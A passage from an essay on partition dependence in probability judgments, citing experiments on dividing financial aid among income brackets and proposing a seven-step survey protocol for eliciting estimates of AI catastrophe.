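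Warning people that the categories are arbitrary seems to do little. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people, mostly students, to divide a university's financial aid budget among six income brackets, and told them the brackets were arbitrary. Participants allocated 94.7 percent of the money to families with incomes of $75,000 or less when five of the six brackets covered those families, but 49.4 percent when only one did.

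Equal shares would have been 83 and 17 percent, so the linear formula implies a weight of 68 percent on equal shares. The effect was still clear in a second experiment, in which 98 people saw both sets of brackets and used the last digit of their student number to choose between them. These people were dividing money, and a wish to be fair may have encouraged equal shares, so a warning might work better for probabilities.

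Rewards for accuracy haven't eliminated the bias either, since Sonnemann and colleagues found it in markets where traders had money at stake. How rewards are calculated could matter for small probabilities, because the usual squared-error score barely penalizes tripling them. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes saying 3 percent instead of 1 about eleven times as much as saying 52 instead of 50. But no scoring rule can reward a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward if it came true.

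### A protocol for AI catastrophe

No study has tested a full set of these remedies on estimates of AI catastrophe. The protocol below combines the best-supported steps, starting with three forms about the same event. The last two columns show each formula's predicted averages if the evidence supports 1 percent and λ is 0.8.

| Form | Lines for catastrophe | Lines for no catastrophe | Linear formula | Odds formula |
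| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 16.8% | 3.2% |

1. Define the catastrophe once, with a threshold and a date, such as AI killing at least a tenth of the world's population by 2100. Use the same definition on every form. This follows from logic, since a gap between forms means little if the events differ.

2. Let respondents practice on events with known probabilities, from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, using the same answer format as the main question. The survey that changed people's answers from percentages to odds shows how much the format and examples can matter. That practice with a wide range of examples improves accuracy is an inference.

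3. Before respondents see any other question about AI risk, randomly give each of them form A, B or C, and tell them that the answers must total 100 percent. Experiments support random assignment as a way to detect partition dependence, and asking this question first prevents carryover from later ones. Using it for AI catastrophe is an inference. With answers as varied as those in the AI Impacts survey, about 230 people per form would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the 6-point gap between A and B under the linear formula. The 0.6-point gap under the odds formula would take roughly 24,000.

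4. Use the third form to check the formulas. Under the linear formula, form A's average should fall halfway between those of B and C. Under the odds formula, the odds on form A should equal the geometric mean of the odds on B and C. This check is a deduction from the formulas, and forms B and C also unpack different sides of the question, so a clean result would support a formula without proving it.

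5. To compare scenarios, ask respondents to assume that a catastrophe has happened and to divide 100 percent among its possible causes, including "other". Randomly give half of them a list that splits misuse into several lines and the other half a list that splits loss of control. Multiplying each share by the person's overall probability is arithmetic, but the size of the partition effect on the shares is unknown.

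6. In a later session, ask for the probability of each scenario directly, mixed in with unrelated questions, and compare each person's sum with her answer for the whole. The benefit of spacing related questions comes from tests on general knowledge. Show her any conflict and let her revise her answers, but keep the originals, because a revision may reflect arithmetic instead of new thinking.

7. Publish the results for each form separately, then the corrected values under both formulas with their margins of error. If one correction gives 1 percent and the other gives 0.3, report both. Don't weight people by consistency unless the results also show what happens without the weights, since no test has shown that consistent judges are more accurate about catastrophes.
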